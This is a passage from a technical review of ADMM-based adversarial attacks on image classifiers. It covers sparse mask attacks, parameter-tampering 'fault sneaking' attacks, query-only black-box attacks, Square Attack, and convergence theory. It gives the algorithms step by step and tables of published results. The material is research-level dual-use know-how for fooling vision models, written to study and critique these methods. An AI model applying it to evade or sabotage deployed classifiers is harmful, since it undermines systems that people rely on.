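where ½ stands for the vector whose entries are all ½. The proof is short. Inside the box, each entry is within ½ of the centre, so (v_i − ½)² is at most ¼, and it equals ¼ only when v_i is 0 or 1. The n terms can therefore add up to n/4 only if every entry is 0 or 1.

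For n = 2, the box is a square with sides of length 1, and the sphere is a circle around (½, ½) with a radius of about 0.71. The corners of the square are that far from the centre and the middle of each side is 0.5 away, so the circle passes through the four corners and lies outside the square everywhere else. For example, the point (1.2, 0.6) is on the circle but not in the square.

The box is convex, but the sphere is not, because it is only a surface and the midpoint between any two distinct points on it lies inside. The sphere is therefore the only nonconvex part of the reformulated binary constraint.

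Wu and Ghanem compared this approach with relaxation on image segmentation, which assigns each pixel to the foreground or the background. For an image of 500,000 pixels, the objective's lowest possible value was −178,820. Their method reached −178,029 in 29 seconds, while the relaxation reached −172,446 in 127 seconds. An exact algorithm took 0.7 seconds, but it works only for objectives with a special structure, which a neural network's loss does not generally have.

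### The alternating updates

Fan and colleagues give the mask two copies, p in the box and q on the sphere. Each copy has a dual variable, and so does the budget. Starting with every r_i at 0 and every v_i at 1, the attack alternates between these updates:

1. **Magnitudes:** with v fixed, take gradient steps on r to reduce the objective.
2. **Box copy:** add the scaled dual variable to v and clip every entry to between 0 and 1. The result is p.
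3. **Sphere copy:** add the other scaled dual variable to v to get a point a, and set q = ½ + (√n/2)·(a − ½)/‖a − ½‖₂.
4. **Mask:** with r fixed, take gradient steps on v to reduce the objective plus the ADMM terms, which pull v towards p and q and its sum towards k.
5. **Dual variables:** add ρ times the remaining disagreement to each.

(The paper's formula for the last step subtracts the dual variables from v where it should subtract the copies.)

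From a = (0.7, 0.4), the box projection leaves its copy unchanged, while the sphere projection moves its copy away from the centre to (1.13, 0.18). The two copies can be equal only at a corner, so the mask has to settle at one.

The gradient of the loss with respect to v_i is r_i times the slope of the loss at that entry. The mask step is therefore less likely to remove a selected entry if its change contributes strongly to producing the target label. If v_i reaches zero, r_i stops changing because it no longer affects the objective, but later mask steps can select the entry again.

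The attack runs at most ten rounds, each with 2,000 gradient steps on the magnitudes and 2,000 on the mask. That is at most 40,000 gradient evaluations for one λ and 240,000 for all six. Fan and colleagues leave the box constraint on the image out of the optimisation and clip the result afterwards. In the SparseFool experiments, clipping had undone most of the sparse ℓ1 perturbations.

### What the sphere costs

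The projection onto the sphere can choose different entries for two nearly identical points. For example, it maps (0.51, 0.49) to (1, 0) and (0.49, 0.51) to (0, 1). ADMM can correct a bad early choice only if ρ is small enough for the objective to outweigh it.

For example, take two entries with a budget of one and start the mask v at (0.4, 0.6). Suppose choosing the first entry instead of the second would lower the objective by 1, and the objective changes linearly in between. The sphere copy starts at (0, 1), the wrong corner. With ρ = 4, an exact mask step that respects the budget moves v to (0.125, 0.875). The sphere copy stays at (0, 1), and v reaches the same point in the next iteration. With ρ = 0.5, the first mask step moves v straight to (1, 0), and the sphere copy then moves there too. Any fixed ρ below 2 leads to the right entry, and any fixed ρ above 2 leads to the wrong one.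 The copies agree at the end in both cases, so their agreement doesn't show whether the choice was good.

This is a reason to start with a small ρ and increase it. Fan and colleagues start at 0.005 for the box and sphere and 0.0001 for the budget. They multiply each value by 1.01 after every iteration, up to limits of 20, 10 and 100 respectively. Ten increases would raise ρ by only 10%, so "iteration" presumably means an inner step. The three values would then reach their limits after about 760 to 1,390 steps. A faster increase fixes the mask before the attack has compared the entries properly, while a slower one may leave fractional values in the mask at the end.

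The convergence guarantees do not rule out a bad choice of entries. For quadratic objectives, Wu and Ghanem prove convergence to a binary point that satisfies the KKT conditions, the standard first-order conditions for an optimum. But every binary vector that meets the other constraints satisfies those conditions, whatever the objective, because the multipliers for the box and sphere constraints can offset any gradient at a binary point. The proof also assumes that the changes in the dual variables shrink to zero. Those changes are proportional to the differences between the copies, so the assumption already implies that these differences shrink to zero. Wu and Ghanem acknowledge that they can't guarantee the assumption in all cases, though it held in their experiments.

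The journal version, Wu and Ghanem's *lp-Box ADMM* (2019), proves convergence for a slightly altered problem, to a point close to a stationary feasible point of the original. This does not guarantee the best binary vector. Fan and colleagues claim no convergence guarantee for the attack, since gradient descent solves the magnitude and mask steps only approximately, but they report that the attack always converged in practice.

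Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp-Peak Functions for Exactly Penalizing Binary Integer Programming*, tested the box-and-sphere method on a different task, recovering a binary vector from linear measurements. On their scale, exact recovery scores 1 and an all-zero answer scores 0. With 10,000 entries, a squared-error objective and no noise, the method scored 1 in 27 seconds, while a relaxation scored 0.66 in three seconds. With 100,000 entries, the method took 1,253 seconds and scored −5.5, meaning the error vector was more than six times as long as the true vector. An ImageNet photograph of the size used in these attacks has 268,203 entries.

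However, size may not be the cause. Above 10,000 entries, Zhou and colleagues also stopped rescaling the measurements, which multiplied the objective by the number of measurements. They report no change in the ADMM settings, so the balance between ρ and the objective changed too.

Their own solver recovered the larger vector exactly in nine seconds. It also uses ADMM, but replaces the sphere with a penalty that has a sharp peak between 0 and 1, such as 1 − |2v_i − 1|. A smooth penalty such as v_i(1 − v_i) is flat at ½, so a solver can get stuck there. The sharp penalty has a slope of magnitude 2 on either side of its peak, and with enough weight it makes every local minimum binary. The solver may still stop at a suboptimal local minimum.

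### Results on images

Fan and colleagues used the same types of network and the same numbers of images and targets as the StrAttack experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tuned the other attacks to change about as many entries as Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack changed on average. The table gives averages over the nine targets, with times from the paper's supplement. "PGD, sparse" is a version of PGD that limits both the number of changes and the size of each.

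| Dataset | Attack | Success | Changed entries | ℓ2 size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, sparse | 98.6% | 555 | 1.169 | 0.19 s |
| | SparseFool | 99.9% | 553 | 1.041 | 0.54 s |
| | Carlini and Wagner, ℓ0 | 100% | 603 | 0.805 | 11 s |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 543 | 0.524 | 80 s |
| | Mask attack | 100% | 539 | 0.435 | 63 s |
| ImageNet | PGD, sparse | 95.6% | 56,919 | 4.508 | 1.5 s |
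| | SparseFool | 80.6% | 59,940 | 1.219 | 17 s |
| | Carlini and Wagner, ℓ0 | 100% | 70,885 | 1.117 | 319 s |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 58,581 | 0.974 | 1,443 s |
| | Mask attack | 100% | 56,218 | 0.719 | 1,139 s |

The mask attack's perturbations have the smallest ℓ2 size in the table on both datasets, 17% below StrAttack's on CIFAR-10 and 26% below on ImageNet. The attack is somewhat faster than StrAttack but hundreds of times slower than sparse PGD. Of the other baselines, the one-pixel attack succeeded on 5% of targets on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet, and CornerSearch, which samples promising pixels, succeeded on 59% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet.

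The numbers of changed entries are similar because of the tuning, so they are weak evidence of which attack is sparsest. The budgets are also large. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 603 colour values, or at least 201 pixels, whereas it needed about 20 pixels on a similar network in the 2018 ADMM experiments. The main comparison therefore tests how small the changes can be when about a fifth of the image may change. Fan and colleagues also ran their attack on CIFAR-10 with k as low as 20. Smaller budgets increased the ℓ2 size and the individual changes but reduced the ℓ1 size.

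Fan and colleagues also tested the mask attack on a CIFAR-10 network that they had adversarially trained with PGD for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. The attack succeeded on every target for the 752 images that the network classified correctly. Its perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 2.03, compared with 4.75 for Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack. StrAttack succeeded only 52% of the time. Fan and colleagues conclude that this training does not protect against sparse attacks, but the mask attack's largest change averaged 0.38, about twelve times the training budget.

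The separate mask also lets an attacker add linear constraints on where the changes go. One constraint could exclude a region, and another could require more changes in the background than in the foreground.

Other sparse attacks choose entries without ADMM. *GreedyFool* (2020) selects pixels greedily, removes unnecessary ones in a second stage, and reports changing a third as many pixels as the best earlier attack in its tests. *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) uses the Frank–Wolfe method to optimise magnitude and sparsity together. *Sparse-PGD* is fast enough that the paper uses it for adversarial training, which would be impractical with an attack that takes a minute per image.

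### Changing the network instead of the image

An attacker can also leave the images alone and change the network's stored parameters. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, look for a small change δ to the parameters θ that gives S chosen images new labels while R − S other images keep theirs. They solve

minimise D(δ) + Σ c_i·g_i(θ + δ),

where D is the ℓ0 or ℓ2 size and the sum runs over all R images. For each of the S images, g_i is Carlini and Wagner's hinge loss for the new label. For each of the others it is max(−m(x_i), 0), which is zero as long as the network still classifies the image correctly.

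ADMM again separates the size from the network, but this attack needs neither a mask nor a sphere. It gives δ a copy z and, for the ℓ0 count, updates z by hard thresholding, as in the 2018 ADMM attack. The other step linearises the losses, as in StrAttack, with a weight α that keeps δ near its previous value:

δ_new = (ρ(z + s) + αRδ − Σ∇g_i) / (αR + ρ).

Each iteration therefore takes one gradient per image, with no inner optimiser.

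Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on an MNIST network with 99.5% accuracy and a CIFAR-10 network with 79.5%. To change the label of one MNIST image, without having to preserve the labels of any others, the attack altered 222 of the 2,010 parameters in the last layer or 14,016 of the 205,000 in the first fully connected layer. Changing only the last layer's biases worked for one image, with two parameters altered, but failed for four images because a bias shifts a class's logit by the same amount for every input.

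Preserving the labels of other images requires changing many more parameters. To change one label and preserve nine, the ℓ0 attack altered 1,026 parameters, about half of the last layer. The ℓ2 attack altered 1,431, but the ℓ2 norm of its change was less than half that of the ℓ0 attack.

The next table gives accuracy on the full test set after the attack altered the last layer:

| Images in the objective (R) | MNIST, S = 1 | MNIST, S = 16 | CIFAR-10, S = 1 | CIFAR-10, S = 16 |
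|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.2% | 29.7% | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 35.4% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 76.4% |

With only 50 images in the objective, the altered network makes many mistakes on images outside it. With 1,000, changing one label lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. An earlier parameter attack lowered accuracy by at least 3.86 and 2.35 points, respectively.

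The attack almost always succeeded when S was below ten. For larger S, around ten images received the intended new label, however many the attacker requested. The accuracies for S = 16 therefore come from networks in which some of the intended changes probably failed.

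## ADMM attacks that see only the classifier's outputs

The ADMM attacks described so far all use the network's gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot compute. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradients with information from queries to the classifier. Splitting the problem helps because only one ADMM step needs these queries. The steps that handle the perturbation's size and the box constraint use formulas instead.

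### Where the queries go

The attack is targeted and minimises

f(x0 + δ) + γD(δ)

subject to the box constraint and |δ_i| ≤ ε for every entry. Here f is a loss for the target label, D is usually the squared ℓ2 size, and γ is its weight. ADMM gives δ a copy z. The classifier sees δ, while z handles the size and both limits. With a scaled dual variable s, one iteration is:

1. **Size step:** multiply δ − s by ρ/(ρ + 2γ) and clip each entry to the range that the box and ε allow. The result is z.
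2. **Query step:** estimate the gradient ĝ of f at the current δ, then set δ to (ηδ + ρ(z + s) − ĝ)/(η + ρ).
3. **Dual update:** add z − δ to s.

The query step is StrAttack's linearised step with an estimated gradient in place of the true one. Without the linearisation, each iteration would need an inner optimiser and could take thousands of gradient estimates. Measuring the perturbation by its ℓ1 norm or its number of nonzero entries (ℓ0) instead changes only the size step.

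Methods other than ADMM can also handle the perturbation's size and the box constraint without querying the classifier. Here one formula handles both, so an attacker could take an estimated gradient step and then apply a similar formula directly to δ, with no copy or dual variable. *Obtaining Lower Query Complexities through Lightweight Zeroth-Order Proximal Gradient Algorithms* (2024) tests methods of this type on attacks with ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties. ADMM's extra variables are more useful when no single formula covers all the terms, as with StrAttack's overlapping groups.

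### Gradient estimates from random directions

For an input with n entries, the estimate is

ĝ = (n/(νQ)) · Σ [f(x0 + δ + νu_j) − f(x0 + δ)]·u_j,

where u_1 to u_Q are random directions of length 1 and ν is the distance moved along each. Each difference, divided by ν, approximates the slope of the loss in one direction. Suppose n = 2 and the loss is linear with gradient (3, 1). The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a slope of 2.6 and gives the estimate (3.12, 4.16). The direction (0.8, −0.6) has a slope of 1.8 and gives (2.88, −2.16). Their average is exactly (3, 1), because two perpendicular directions cover the plane.

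Zhao and colleagues use Q = 20 directions, which takes 21 queries per estimate because every difference reuses the loss at δ. The query-limited attack, which is based on natural evolution strategies (NES), instead compares the loss at δ + νu and δ − νu. This cancels the leading error from curvature but takes 40 queries for 20 directions. ZOO, an earlier black-box version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, estimates the gradient one entry at a time, so a full estimate takes at least n queries.

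Twenty directions cover very little of an image's space. If the loss is nearly linear over the distance ν, the average squared error of the estimate is

((n − 1)/Q)·‖∇f‖₂².

Doubling Q therefore halves the variance. For Q = 20, the formula gives:

| Dataset | Entries n | Typical length of ĝ relative to the gradient | Typical cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 12.4 | 0.08 |
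| ImageNet | 268,203 | 116 | 0.009 |

On an ImageNet photograph, the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient and over 100 times as long. The attack can still make progress because the errors point in random directions and partly cancel over many steps. This cancellation requires short steps, which a large η provides.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Zeroth-Order Online Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, had already combined ADMM with this kind of estimate and analysed the effect of the dimension n. In their online setting, the loss may change at every iteration, and they measure error by the average regret, the gap between the average loss incurred and that of the best fixed solution in hindsight. With exact gradients, the bound on this regret after T iterations scales as 1/√T. With one random direction per iteration it scales as √n/√T, and with q directions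 as √(1 + n/q)/√T.

The bound also implies that using more directions greatly reduces the number of iterations but saves at most about half of the queries. Reaching a given regret takes about 1 + n/q times as many iterations as with exact gradients. (The paper's abstract gives the slowdown for one direction as √n times more iterations, but √n is the factor in the error, and the number of iterations grows by a factor of n.) Each iteration takes q + 1 queries, so the total is proportional to (1 + n/q)(q + 1). For a digit image, this product is 1,570 with one direction, 844 with 20, and 1,570 with 784.

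The analysis assumes a convex, smooth loss, which a deep network does not have. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2019) extends the theory to non-convex problems. The experiments by Liu and colleagues also had far fewer variables than an attack on a typical photograph. When they blended 237 models that predict music ratings, batches of 50 samples largely removed the slowdown, but an ImageNet photograph has over 1,000 times as many variables.

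### Attacks with scores and attacks with labels

If the classifier returns a probability P_i for each label, the loss is Carlini and Wagner's hinge loss with log-probabilities in place of logits:

max(max log P_i − log P_t, −κ).

Zhao and colleagues take logarithms of the probabilities because one class usually dominates, which makes the raw values uninformative. The logarithms recover the logit differences exactly, since converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from each. An attacker who sees unrounded probabilities can therefore compute the original loss without seeing the logits. If the classifier rounds its output to a few decimals, small probabilities become zero and their logarithms are undefined.

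When the classifier returns only a label, the loss is −1 for the target label and 1 for any other. This loss is flat on both sides of the boundary, so it has no slope to estimate. Zhao and colleagues smooth it by averaging over ten random points close to the current image. If seven of the ten have the target label, the average is −0.4, and it changes as the image moves towards or away from the boundary. Far from the boundary, all ten points usually have the same label and the average is flat again, so the attack starts from an image that already has the target label and moves towards x0. Each gradient estimate needs 21 of these averages, or 210 queries.

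### Bayesian optimisation in the query step

The second variant, BO-ADMM, estimates no gradients. It fits a statistical model to the values that the query step has to minimise, which are f(x0 + δ) plus the quadratic term that keeps δ close to z + s. The model is a Gaussian process. For any untested δ, it gives a predicted value μ and an uncertainty σ, which is small near points that the attacker has already queried. The next query goes to the point with the largest expected improvement on the lowest value so far, l:

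(l − μ)·Φ((l − μ)/σ) + σ·φ((l − μ)/σ),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution.

For example, let l = 0.5. A point with a predicted value of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.10. A point with a predicted value of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.15, so the attack tries it first, although its predicted value is worse. The search for the best point uses only the model and does not query the classifier.

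This saves queries but adds computation. After k queries, the attacker has to invert a k × k matrix repeatedly while fitting the model's parameters, and each inversion takes time roughly proportional to k³. The model also has a separate length scale for every entry, which determines how quickly the loss varies with that entry. For a digit image, the attacker must fit 784 length scales from about 50 observations, so the fit can reveal little about which pixels matter. Zhao and colleagues give no running times for either variant.

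### Success, size and queries in 2019

The tests used the same types of MNIST and CIFAR-10 network as the 2018 experiments, with 200 images per dataset and nine targets per image. ZO-ADMM is the variant that estimates gradients. The transfer attack uses a substitute network, and the boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and takes random steps along the decision boundary towards x0.

| Dataset | Access | Attack | Success | ℓ2 size | Queries |
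|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradients | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 1.96 | – |
| | Substitute | Transfer | 30.6% | 4.55 | – |
| | Scores | ZOO | 98.8% | 1.98 | 12,161 |
| | Scores | ZO-ADMM | 98.3% | 1.98 | 494 |
| | Scores | BO-ADMM | 87% | 7.7 | 52 |
| | Labels | Boundary | 99% | 2.21 | 25,328 |
| | Labels | ZO-ADMM | 100% | 2.17 | 7,603 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradients | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.33 | – |
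| | Substitute | Transfer | 8.5% | 3.85 | – |
| | Scores | ZOO | 97.6% | 0.36 | 9,982 |
| | Scores | ZO-ADMM | 98.7% | 0.42 | 421 |
| | Scores | BO-ADMM | 84.1% | 5.29 | 46 |
| | Labels | Boundary | 100% | 0.42 | 16,720 |
| | Labels | ZO-ADMM | 100% | 0.42 | 6,213 |

When the classifier returns scores, ZO-ADMM uses 96% fewer queries than ZOO on both datasets. Its perturbations are the same size as ZOO's on MNIST and 16% larger on CIFAR-10. When the classifier returns only labels, ZO-ADMM uses 70% fewer queries than the boundary attack on MNIST (the paper reports 62%) and 63% fewer on CIFAR-10.

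BO-ADMM cuts queries by a further factor of nine, but it fails more often and its perturbations are four times as large on MNIST and nearly 13 times as large on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 size of 5.29 on CIFAR-10 means a typical change of about 24 brightness levels in every colour value, so these perturbations are hard to call small. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to BO-ADMM's imprecise control over the perturbation. They also tried a hybrid that uses Bayesian optimisation in early iterations and estimated gradients afterwards. It reached ZO-ADMM's ℓ2 sizes with 380 queries on MNIST and 320 on CIFAR-10, about a quarter fewer than ZO-ADMM used.

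For the attacks that use scores, the query counts include only queries up to the first success. ZO-ADMM then continues to shrink the perturbation, so the sizes in the table may come from a later point that took more queries. The paper compares ZO-ADMM with the hybrid as if the query counts and sizes came from the same point, but it doesn't confirm that they do.

Zhao and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with 100 ImageNet images, nine random targets per image and ε = 0.05. They report no BO-ADMM results for ImageNet. The Bandits attack reuses its previous gradient estimate and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

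| Access | Attack | Untargeted success | Untargeted queries | Targeted success | Targeted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | ZOO | 90% | 15,631 | 78% | 2,110,000 |
| Scores | Query-limited (NES) | 100% | 4,785 | 98% | 34,128 |
| Scores | Bandits | 94% | 1,259 | – | – |
| Scores | ZO-ADMM | 98% | 891 | 97% | 16,058 |
| Labels | Label-only NES | – | – | 92% | 1,890,000 |
| Labels | ZO-ADMM | 100% | 11,742 | 94% | 1,520,000 |

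The label-only counts include all queries made until the perturbation is as small as ZOO's was at its first success. For the targeted attack with scores, the paper's supplement lists about 160,000 queries, ten times the number in the table, with no explanation for the difference. Another comparison in the supplement supports the lower number. It lists 16,390 queries for ZO-ADMM and 43,547 for AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO that searches a smaller space.

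The large query savings over ZOO are weak evidence that splitting itself helps. Zhao and colleagues credit the linearised query step, which replaces thousands of gradient estimates with one. That would explain savings over an ADMM attack without linearisation, but ZOO has no ADMM subproblem to solve. A likelier reason is that ZOO estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time. The savings are smaller over attacks that also use random directions, at 53% over NES for targeted attacks and 29% over Bandits for untargeted ones. NES uses nearly twice as many queries per direction, which could account for much of the 53%. The paper doesn't test the same gradient estimator without ADMM.

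The clearest benefit of splitting is that it makes the measure of perturbation size easy to change. On MNIST, the ℓ0 version of ZO-ADMM changed 18.5 pixels on average, the ℓ1 version had an average ℓ1 size of 10.5, and the ℓ2 version had an average ℓ2 size of 1.93. The corresponding figures for the 2018 ADMM attacks, which use gradients, were 15.7, 10.6 and 1.87 for random targets on a similar network. The gap is much wider on ImageNet, where the supplement reports an average ℓ2 size of 3.5 for ZO-ADMM's targeted perturbations, about six times that of the 2018 attack.

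### Square Attack and later methods

A few months later, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) used no gradient estimates. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, the attack starts by changing each column of pixels by +ε or −ε at random in each colour channel. It then picks a random square, sets the change in each channel of that square to +ε or −ε, and keeps the result if the margin falls. Each attempt takes one query, and the squares shrink as the search continues.

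In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 99.7% of images and took 197 queries on average, compared with 891 for ZO-ADMM in the earlier tests. The images and implementations differed, but both papers also report results for Bandits, which took 1.4 times as many queries as ZO-ADMM in one and 4.9 times as many as Square Attack in the other. These ratios suggest that Square Attack needs a bit under a third of ZO-ADMM's queries. The comparison slightly disadvantages ZO-ADMM because its objective also keeps the perturbation's ℓ2 size down. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that attacks which minimise size need far more queries.

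Much of Square Attack's efficiency comes from changing pixels in uniform squares. On a ResNet-50, it needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of randomly chosen pixels, each with its own sign. Convolutional networks process small neighbourhoods of pixels, so a uniform square affects them more than scattered changes do. ZO-ADMM's random directions don't exploit this structure.

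Square Attack also weakens the case for Bayesian optimisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe earlier Bayesian attacks as competitive only when queries are very few. Their attack did better than one of those Bayesian attacks even within the first 200 queries, but they did not test BO-ADMM.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks under one protocol. Square Attack was the best random search, and SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, was the best gradient estimator. MCG was the best attack overall when the classifier returned scores, and CISA was the best when it returned only labels. Both also use the gradients of a substitute network to find useful directions before sending a query. This saves queries on the target but requires a suitable substitute, and training one for ImageNet takes a lot of computation.

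Later papers report low query counts for attacks that see the classifier's scores, though not always for comparable tasks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that Square Attack needs a few dozen queries and label-only attacks need thousands. The Square Attack figure is closer to the attack's medians, 24 on Inception v3 and 11 on ResNet-50, than to its averages, which a few difficult images raise. Targeted attacks are harder, and *RobustBlack* (2024) warns that random search may be inefficient for them. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that its targeted, label-only attack uses over 70% fewer queries than earlier methods when the budget is small. The attack guides its search with the edges in an image of the target class.

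Gradient estimation remains in use. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) list it with random search as one of two common approaches, and they describe ZO-ADMM's estimator, with Gaussian directions, as widely used. Researchers have since improved how the estimates are made and used. On an attack against a digit classifier, the method in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) needed a third as many iterations as a plain estimator, and a quarter as many when it reused earlier queries, whereas ZO-ADMM discards its 20 probes after every step. In a similar test, the method in *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025) reduced the average number of iterations from about 15,500 to 2,900. One of the baselines in that paper, ZO-AdaMM, is an adaptive momentum method, not a form of ADMM, despite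 its similar name.

This recent work makes little use of ADMM. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, adapt six established attacks to search the internal representation of an image generator, and none of the six uses ADMM. With 720 queries per image, their basic method lowered the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%. However, it sets no limit on the final pixel changes, so this query count is not comparable with ZO-ADMM's. ADMM may still be used elsewhere, particularly for objectives with several awkward terms, but the methods that now need the fewest queries rely on image structure or substitute networks instead.

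## Whether the splitting converges and how it compares with other solvers

ADMM attacks succeeded on nearly every image in many of their developers' tests. Those results do not show whether the copies of the perturbation always come to agree, or whether another solver would have found smaller perturbations with the same computation. Proofs that ADMM converges assume conditions that the attacks mostly violate.

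### Guarantees for convex problems

ADMM converges under very mild conditions when it alternates between two blocks of variables and both functions are convex. *Convergence Analysis of Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Hong, Luo and Razaviyayn, 2014) summarises known results showing that the error after t iterations falls in proportion to 1/t, or 1/t² for an accelerated version. With three or more blocks updated in turn, ADMM can diverge even on a convex problem.

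A linear rate is faster, because the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per iteration. In the two-entry example with ρ = 20, that factor was 11. Hong and Luo (2012), in *On the Linear Convergence of the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, prove a linear rate for any number of blocks. The proof requires every function to be convex, with a non-smooth part that is either polyhedral, like the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sizes, or a sum of ℓ1 and group norms. It also requires each block to range over a bounded polyhedron and the dual update to take a sufficiently small step. A targeted attack on a linear classifier can meet these conditions under ℓ1, ℓ∞ or squared ℓ2, because the region of the target label is a polyhedron and the box bounds it.

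Zhao and colleagues claim that, for attacks on deep networks, ADMM converges linearly and faster than earlier iterative attacks, and that it adds no sub-optimality beyond that of ordinary gradient-based training methods. For the rate, they cite two attack papers and two ADMM papers, including Hong and Luo's. Hong and Luo's theorem does not cover a deep network, whose target region is not convex. It also does not cover the ℓ0 attack, even on a linear classifier, and the two-entry example with ρ = 10 cycled.

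A convergence rate per iteration would also be a poor measure of speed, because one iteration of the ℓ2 ADMM attack can take 9,000 gradient evaluations, while one step of the iterated fast gradient method takes one.

### What the non-convex proofs require

Hong and colleagues prove convergence for a family of non-convex problems that resembles a simple ADMM attack. In these problems, one copy of the variable appears in a smooth function, which may be non-convex. The other copy appears in a convex function, which may have kinks, and must stay within a convex set. In an attack, the smooth function would be the weighted classification loss c·f, while the perturbation's size and the box constraint would apply to the other copy.

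Smooth here means that the gradient cannot change abruptly. There must be a constant L such that moving z by a distance d changes the gradient of c·f by at most L·d. The proof then compares how much each step raises or lowers the augmented Lagrangian:

1. After the z-step and the dual update, the dual variable u equals the gradient of c·f at z.
2. If z has moved by d, then u has changed by at most L·d.
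3. The dual update therefore raises the augmented Lagrangian by at most L²d²/ρ.
4. The z-step lowers it by at least γd²/2, where γ is the smallest upward curvature of the function that the z-step minimises.
5. The whole iteration lowers the augmented Lagrangian if ργ > 2L².

The quadratic penalty contributes curvature ρ, and the loss can reduce it by at most L, so γ is at least ρ − L. Substituting this into the last condition gives ρ > 2L. Above that threshold, the augmented Lagrangian keeps decreasing, and since it is bounded below, the changes in the copies shrink to zero.

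*Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (Wang, Yin and Zeng, 2015) extends the result to far more functions. The copy that ADMM updates first can have almost any function, including the ℓ0 count, or a non-convex constraint such as the sphere in the mask attack. The function of the copy updated last must still be smooth. When two copies have to be equal, the proof requires ρ > 4L + 2. The guaranteed rate is much slower than linear. After k iterations, the measure of how far the best iterate is from stationary falls faster than 1/√k, so under this guarantee a tenfold improvement could take about a hundred times as many iterations.

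Both proofs guarantee convergence only to a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. This point may not be the smallest adversarial perturbation, or even adversarial. For example, suppose the attack on the classifier with a margin of 0.6 and gradient (3, 1) minimises the ℓ1 size plus c times the hinge loss. Lowering the first entry by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the size and removes 0.3c from the weighted loss. With c = 0.3, that reduction is only 0.09, so the unperturbed image is the optimum. ADMM would correctly converge to it, and the attack would fail.

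### Where the attacks fall outside the theory

The gradient of a ReLU network has no finite Lipschitz constant L. If the slope of the margin jumps from −4 to −2.5 where a unit switches off, L must be at least 1,500 for two points 0.001 apart on either side of the switch, and at least 1.5 million for two points a millionth apart. The hinge loss adds another jump at the decision boundary, where its gradient drops to zero. An attacker can't expect the iterates to avoid this jump, because the smallest adversarial perturbation puts the input on the boundary.

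Smooth activations and a smoothed loss would remove this obstacle, but the 2018 attack also violates other conditions of the theorems. Its tanh substitution for the box constraint turns the requirement that the copies be equal into a non-linear equation, and the theorems allow only linear ones. Imposing the box directly on z would not help, since a hard limit makes the function in the last step non-smooth.

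The z-step is also inexact. Wang and colleagues allow errors whose sum over all iterations is finite, provided the iterates stay bounded. The errors must therefore shrink toward zero, for example like 1/k² at iteration k, rather than stay at a level such as 0.01. Zhao and colleagues run Adam for the same number of steps in every iteration, which does not guarantee that the error shrinks. In *Analysis of the alternating direction method of multipliers for nonconvex problems*, Harwood (2019) assumes only local solutions of the steps, which is closer to what an attacker can compute. He still obtains a local convergence result, but such results usually apply to runs that start near a solution.

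StrAttack replaces the inner optimiser with one linearised step. Xu and colleagues say that a convergence proof for linearised ADMM, given in *Linearized ADMM for Non-convex Non-smooth Optimization with Convergence Analysis* (Liu, Shen and Gu, 2017), gives their approach "theoretical validity". The proof allows a single gradient step in place of an exact solution, but it requires a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU networks with the hinge loss.

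StrAttack's three copies violate a second condition, that the last copy must be able to satisfy every equation linking the copies, whatever values the first ones take. In StrAttack, the network's copy z must equal δ, w and y, which is impossible when those three differ. Wang and colleagues impose the same condition and give an example in which ADMM fails without it. One copy must lie on a line, and the other must be one of three isolated points. Only one of those points is on the line, but from some starting values ADMM moves the second copy between the other two forever. Because StrAttack violates the condition, the cited theorem does not guarantee that it converges. The example does not show that StrAttack would cycle, though, because StrAttack's constraints are convex. The refined version of StrAttack, which uses one copy besides z, meets the condition.

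StrAttack's suggested settings are also outside the proven range. Even if the other conditions held, Liu and colleagues' bounds for three copies would require ρ to be at least η², where η is the weight that keeps z near its previous value. StrAttack starts with η = 5, so ρ would have to be at least 25, but Xu and colleagues suggest ρ = 1. The theorem also assumes a fixed η, while StrAttack's grows. When the theorem's conditions hold, the differences between copies vanish and any limit point is stationary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a limit point exists.

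### A small network on which the copies never agree

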